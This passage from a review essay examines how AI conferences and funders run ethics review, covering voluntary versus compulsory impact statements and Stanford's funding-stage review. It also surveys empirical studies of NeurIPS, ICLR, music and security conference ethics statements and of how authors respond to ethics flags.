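Srikumar and colleagues suggest that venues may find it easier to start with voluntary review. Researchers could get used to it, organisers could learn how to help them, and authors would have no reason to game the process. The last point is a good one, because an author who can skip an impact statement without penalty has little to gain from writing a misleading one.

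Workshop participants described some AI researchers as enthusiastic about ethics, some as willing but ill-equipped, and some as convinced that it isn't their job. The problem with a voluntary process is that it will attract only the enthusiasts and perhaps some of the willing, but one interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the most troublesome papers come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. Two senior interviewees also recalled a service that let authors ask about the ethics of their papers in advance, which closed because few people used it.

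Bernstein and colleagues asked researchers whether they would go through Stanford's compulsory review again. Of those the board had not asked to respond to its concerns, 37% said they would only if required. Everyone who had gone through further rounds with the board said they would do so voluntarily. The numbers are small, and some people had applied for the grants because of the review, but the results suggest that a requirement can win over people who would not have volunteered.

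Compulsory ethics sections also have drawbacks. When the conference USENIX Security required an ethics section in every paper for 2025, it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they copied text from other papers or had language models write the section. Hantke and colleagues still favour a compulsory section, with a few questions that would let authors show they qualify for an exemption.

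Srikumar and her co-authors don't say how to deal with unwilling researchers or when a voluntary process should become compulsory. They also want to learn what works, but voluntary review would mostly show organisers how volunteers behave. A conference could get better evidence by requiring statements from a random half of its authors and comparing the two groups.

### Is publication too late?

In CIFAR's announcement of the workshop report, Elissa Strome, who runs Canada's national AI strategy there, called conferences "a really smart place to start" because researchers share knowledge at them. But by the time researchers submit a paper, they have usually collected the data and run the experiments. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that conference review mostly prompts reflection after the research, and they cite Stanford's Ethics and Society Review as an example of review at an earlier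 stage.

Stanford's board reviews projects before the university's AI research institute funds them. Applicants describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain how they will reduce them. The institute selects proposals on merit, and at least two board members comment on each. They approve the project or ask for a response, and the institute releases the money only when the process is complete. The board can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

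In the first year, Bernstein and colleagues reviewed 41 proposals. They asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. The team behind one large project wanted to build AI tutors. The board worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to test the system with diverse groups and to consult experts in educational equity.

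In a survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. But in interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change. One of them had reoriented the whole project around privacy. Another interviewee said the board's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so even this review came too late. Bernstein and colleagues also had no measure of what researchers would have done without the board.

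Stanford's review is a good answer to the timing problem for the projects it covers, but it covers only people who want that institute's money. Bernstein and colleagues argue that it doesn't restrict academic freedom because researchers can find funding elsewhere, but that also lets anyone avoid the review. A national funder could close much of this gap. After five years of running the process, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, urged the US National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grants.

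Conference review would still be useful if projects were also reviewed earlier. One Stanford team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which employers or repressive governments could use for surveillance. The board approved the project after the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every resulting paper. Conference reviewers would be well placed to check that promise if they were told about it.

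### Can the field govern itself?

Companies produce a large share of AI research and do not need Stanford's grants. At the workshop, Raji criticised what she called the "over-the-wall" view, in which researchers hand their results to engineers and leave the consequences to them. That view makes even less sense when the researchers and engineers work for the same company.

Companies also have reasons to steer the discussion away from their main business. Prunkl and colleagues suggest looking for ways to reduce the legal and reputational harm from admitting a risk, but they don't say what those ways might be.

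Srikumar and colleagues mention the lack of transparency in company review as one of several challenges. Near the end, they cite work at DeepMind, Meta AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that industry can have a positive effect. This evidence does little to address the transparency problem. Voluntary efforts show that some companies will act when it suits them, but the difficult case is when candour would cost a company money. A conference can reject the company's paper, but the company can still use the method in a product or stop submitting its most sensitive work.

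Three of the commentary's authors worked at technology companies, as did 11 of the 29 workshop participants. They brought useful knowledge of how company laboratories work, and their employment does not make their recommendations wrong. But a forum with so many industry members would need a way to handle disagreements between companies and the public, and the authors do not propose one.

Bernstein and colleagues have a more practical idea for industry. A company could tie ethics review to something its researchers need, such as permission to hire staff or interns. This would solve the timing problem inside the company, but outsiders would still have to trust its reviewers.

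### The 2024 conference proposals

In their 2024 report for the Computing Research Association, Cranor and colleagues recommend specific policies for computing as a whole, including rules on consent, security flaws, generative AI and the retraction of papers. Srikumar and colleagues wanted more experiments before anyone settled on a form of review, but Cranor and colleagues already prefer a separate ethics committee.

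Some of Cranor and colleagues' proposals fill gaps in the commentary. They want conferences to report how many ethics reviews they conduct and the kinds of outcome, while keeping the details of each case confidential. Professional organisations would sponsor only conferences that publish these figures. Srikumar and colleagues had asked organisers to share what they learned, but had given them no particular reason to do so. Cranor and colleagues also ask universities to consider responsible research in promotions, since careful researchers may publish less.

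Cranor and colleagues are also more direct about money, and want every conference to have a clear policy on authors' financial interests. A conference could ban papers whose authors have certain interests, require authors to disclose them, or leave the matter to authors' discretion. Cranor and colleagues do not choose between these options. With disclosure, readers would at least know when a company had paid for an evaluation of its own product, though not what the company had decided to leave out.

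The 2024 report is less ambitious in other respects. Cranor and colleagues expect each subfield to develop its own standards, and they propose no regular forum where organisers could compare them. Counting reviews and outcomes would show how often committees intervene, but not whether authors think differently or change their research as a result, which Srikumar and colleagues most wanted to know.

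## What studies of impact statements and ethics flags have found

Ethics review might get authors to write about harm, to think about it, or to change their research. Suppose a team has built a tool for cloning voices. The team writes about harm if its paper mentions telephone fraud, thinks about harm if someone learns something from having to write that passage, and changes its research if it then withholds the trained model. Mentioning fraud doesn't necessarily mean that review made the team think about it. The team may have worried about fraud long before any conference asked, or it may have copied the sentence from another paper.

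Most studies measure what authors write, because published papers are easy to collect. Studying how authors think mostly requires relying on self-reports, and studying how projects change requires seeing them before and after review.

### Writing about harm

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. The researchers counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter statements by hand. By this measure, only 10% of papers opted out, usually by declaring that the requirement did not apply. NeurIPS had allowed this for very theoretical work, but 75% of theory papers still included a statement. The median statement had 138 words. The shortest had two, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337.

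In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss the societal impact of their work but no longer required it. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* reports a similar gap between compulsory and optional statements at music conferences. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offers authors an optional extra page, while NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement.

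| Conference | Rule | Papers with a statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory | 90% | Ashurst and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 33% | Liu and colleagues |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional | 28% (37 of 133) | *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* |
| NIME 2024 and 2025 | Compulsory | 98% (49 of 50 AI papers) | *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* |

The drop at NeurIPS is the best evidence that requiring impact statements makes authors write them. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers also began to ask specifically about negative impacts and to count the discussion towards the page limit. A search for set phrases can also miss discussions that use other words, although Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the papers their search did not match and found no discussion of social impact.

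It is harder to get authors to write specifically about harm. NIME's instructions mention funding, conflicts of interest and informed consent, and most authors covered these and little else. At ISMIR, eight of the 37 statements did not discuss ethical implications, and six of those only reported IRB approval. At NeurIPS 2020, Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this a crude proxy, and it would miss, for example, the benefit described by an author who writes that a method could help doctors, which uses none of the words on the list.

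Closer readings give a better idea of what the statements contain. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read 35 papers that were online before the 2020 conference. They give no counts but describe authors who treated a technical advance as a social benefit, or who blamed possible harm on malicious users and careless engineers. They also found authors who admitted uncertainty or considered how a safeguard might itself cause harm.

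Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, coded a random sample of 300 statements from the same year. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and employment in 6%. About 64% mentioned who or what field the work might affect, but only 10% indicated when, mostly in loose terms such as "immediate" or "long-term".

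By 2021 the organisers were asking for negative impacts and ways to reduce them. Liu and colleagues read 231 of that year's statements and found that 36% discussed positive impacts, usually alongside negative ones. Only 26 statements proposed a way to reduce harm, and five described one that the authors had carried out. One of these five papers offered a faster approximation to reduce the environmental impact of training large models, though this may well have been the paper's aim regardless of the impact statement.

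The music study also offers some evidence on whether authors leave out risks that could hurt their employers. Of the 29 ISMIR statements that discussed ethical implications, 13 mentioned copyright infringement, but only two of 25 prominent papers on music generation did, and 20 of those 25 had at least one author from industry. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* suggests that companies may be wary of raising the subject. That is plausible, but the researchers picked some of the prominent papers themselves and did not compare company and university papers from the same conference. At NeurIPS 2020, papers written entirely in industry opted out slightly less often than purely academic ones (7% against 11%), although the 7% was only eight papers.

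Making statements compulsory probably has the same effect at general AI conferences as in music, since the effect also appears at NeurIPS. The list of harms doesn't transfer, because copyright and the loss of musicians' jobs are obvious topics for someone who generates songs, while someone developing a new optimisation method has no such list to start from.

### Thinking about harm

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) circulated an anonymous online survey through research channels and social media. They received 50 responses, about three quarters of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Of those who had submitted, 84% wrote the statement without help from outside their group of authors, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% believed that the conference had not taken the statements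 into account at all. These answers fit the prediction by Prunkl and colleagues that authors would put their time into the research instead if the statement hardly affected acceptance.

Respondents' attitudes toward the impact statement requirement varied widely. Some supporters valued the thought process most, while one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey had 50 volunteers, so it cannot show how common either view was. It also cannot show what the supporters would have thought about without the requirement.

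Nanayakkara and colleagues note that authors described impacts as if looking back on finished work, which suggests the statements were probably written near the end of projects. NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced, so the 2020 authors had little chance to write them earlier. A fair test of whether statements make researchers think about impacts earlier would need authors who knew about the rule when they started.

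Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers who had some experience of such rules, and more than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025, which required an ethics section, than for any other conference, and now uses that experience as a baseline for new papers. This is the most direct evidence that a compulsory section can change how someone thinks, but it comes from one person, and some of the other interviewees had taken shortcuts with theirs. Hantke and colleagues also warn that people who care about ethics may have been more willing to take part, and that interviewees may have given answers that sounded good.

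Hantke and colleagues also found that ethics-related vocabulary was largely absent from papers at the four leading security conferences until the late 2000s but appeared in 22% of them by 2024. None of the four yet required an ethics section from everyone, so researchers can start writing about ethics without being forced to. Hantke and colleagues note that the rise may partly reflect growth in research with human participants, where ethics sections were already normal.

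The interviews' findings on whether authors reflect or merely comply probably apply to AI conferences too, because the task is so similar. Their findings on harms apply less well. Security researchers often worry about harm from the study itself, for example when they probe a live system or publish a flaw before the manufacturer has fixed it, and they have long experience of deciding when to disclose flaws. AI researchers have no equivalent convention for a general training method that someone might misuse years later.

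### What reviewers flagged in 2021

Authors may respond differently when a reviewer objects to something specific. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of that year's 9,122 submissions, just under 3%. The chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them even to papers with little chance of acceptance, because they wanted the process to educate authors. They conditionally accepted eight papers whose authors had to address ethical problems, and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

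The flags were unreliable. Only eight papers received flags from more than one reviewer. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review each of 882 papers. The original copies received 23 flags and the duplicates received 22, but only three papers were flagged in both sets. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Others missed papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs found these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names.

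The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. The chairs' percentages imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and disagreed in about 26%. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a paper has an ethical problem, which matters for any study that starts from flagged papers.

Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31%. The chairs report that some authors made significant improvements, but not how many. Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers in more detail. Nearly all the rejected papers are missing from this set, because NeurIPS published a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agreed. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and 6% recommended removing some. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and 27% asked for steps to reduce harm.

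In this group, authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and whenever a reply dealt with suggestions, they were willing to adopt at least some of them. One team agreed to make a real change to its research by replacing a withdrawn collection of tiny images, which it had used only because an earlier paper had. But NeurIPS checked only conditionally accepted papers to see whether authors had followed the advice, so for most papers Liu and colleagues were measuring what authors promised to do. The reply rate was probably higher because authors had already seen their scores, and those close to acceptance had more reason to be agreeable.

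NAACL, a North American conference on language processing, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that seven papers were accepted conditionally, of which six made it into the conference and one was rejected. Most of the conditions concerned how the authors had treated human participants, whether an IRB had approved the study, and whether the data collection complied with websites' terms of service. Many authors could meet these conditions by explaining what they had already done, so the six acceptances don't mean that all six projects changed.

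The NAACL chairs found the process valuable but very hard to do well. They wanted to leave most of these questions to IRBs and universities' legal departments, which can intervene before a study begins. That makes sense for consent and data rights, but it would do little about downstream consequences unless IRBs began reviewing them, which is generally not part of their job. The chairs accept that researchers would have to educate the boards about AI's effects on society.

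### Whether authors change flagged research

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues published the only one of these studies that follows a large number of projects after review has ended. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. From 47,893 submissions to the 2021 to 2026 conferences, they identified 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. The number of flagged papers per year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, and the 2021 records contain no public flags. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

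The researchers then looked for later public versions of those 1,857 papers. Authors often change a title or add co-authors, so the team searched an index of scholarly works using surnames, terms from the abstract and several versions of each title. They ranked the results by similarity, read the 601 best matches and confirmed that 446 were the same project.

For each of the 446, the team found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a change as rhetorical if the authors revised their claims, limitations or discussion of harm but not the technical work. Changes to procedures covered matters such as consent, data access and release, while changes to methods covered data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

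| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetoric | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors made a relevant change to the research in 76 cases, or 17%. Some restricted access to data or removed information that identified people. Others added safety evaluations, checked for leaks, or introduced consent or IRB review.

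To find out why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases chosen for variety. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical issues. An author who wants to get into the next conference will naturally spend more time on problems that several reviewers mentioned.

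The team also invited researchers from the 25 cases to interviews, but only three accepted. One described revisions that mostly added tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third called peer review "really about an editorial process", yet had cut a criticised part of the paper and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. That work seems to go beyond presentation, which suggests that revising a paper can be hard to distinguish from revising the research.

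The study cannot separate the effect of a flag from other reasons for revising a paper, because Nishi and colleagues did not code a comparison group of rejected papers without flags. A team might add a safety evaluation because a technical reviewer wanted more experiments, or because the next conference expects one. If 10% of similar unflagged papers made such changes, flags would account for only seven of the 17 percentage points. Comparing two versions of a paper also does not always show whether the team's practices changed. A new sentence about consent may describe consent that the team had obtained from the start, and six of the 25 closely read cases involved practices that were already in place.

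Still, unless the coders missed many changes, flags led to visible changes in the research in at most 17% of these resubmissions.

The other 83% is not a failure rate, however, because some flags may not have called for a change in the research. Ordinary reviewers raised the flags, and at NeurIPS in 2021 ethics reviewers often found nothing wrong with flagged papers. If the same is true at ICLR, some authors who changed nothing had nothing to fix. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS also asked for additional discussion more often than for action against harm, so some of the 153 authors who made rhetorical changes may have done what the reviewer wanted. To calculate a failure rate, Nishi and colleagues would need to identify the flags that called for a change in the research and count how often authors made one.

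The study's sample of 446 resubmissions covers only 24% of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other teams may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the largest change. The sample also excludes flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes before publication. The eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS suggest that authors comply when acceptance depends on it, although the chairs do not describe what each team changed.

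Nishi and colleagues expect the same mechanisms at NeurIPS and ICML, perhaps at different rates. This is reasonable because authors at all three conferences answer reviewers before a decision and can submit elsewhere afterwards. ICLR may even be a favourable case, because anyone can look up an old flag there, whereas NeurIPS and ICML keep rejected papers private unless their authors choose to make them public.

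A better study is possible because reviewers flag papers so inconsistently that many unflagged submissions must raise the same concerns as flagged ones. Researchers could match the two groups by topic, concern and score, and have coders compare the versions of each paper without knowing which papers reviewers had flagged.

### The evidence the 2022 commentary asked for

Srikumar and her co-authors called for surveys of authors and reviewers, which researchers have only partly carried out. Abuhamad and Rheault had already surveyed authors in 2020, and Hantke and colleagues later interviewed authors and chairs in security. None of these studies surveys a representative sample of authors at a general AI conference, or asks ethics reviewers what they think their advice achieves. The NeurIPS and NAACL chairs published useful figures in 2021, before the commentary appeared. Outside researchers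 conducted the later studies and had to work with what the conferences made public.

The commentary's preliminary measure is how explicit researchers are about downsides. Studies of the 2020 and 2021 statements provide a starting point, but NeurIPS changed its rules between those two years. None of these studies extends the measurement to papers submitted under the checklist, so it is unclear whether researchers have become more explicit since.

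The request for experiments in more subfields has fared somewhat better. Music and security conferences have tried optional pages, compulsory sections and ethics committees, and researchers have examined the results. But each conference applied its rule to all authors at once, so nobody could compare similar authors with and without it. Nishi and colleagues go further than the commentary's preliminary measure by looking for changes in the research itself. None of the studies, including theirs, measures whether such changes reduced harm, which was the commentary's longer-term aim.
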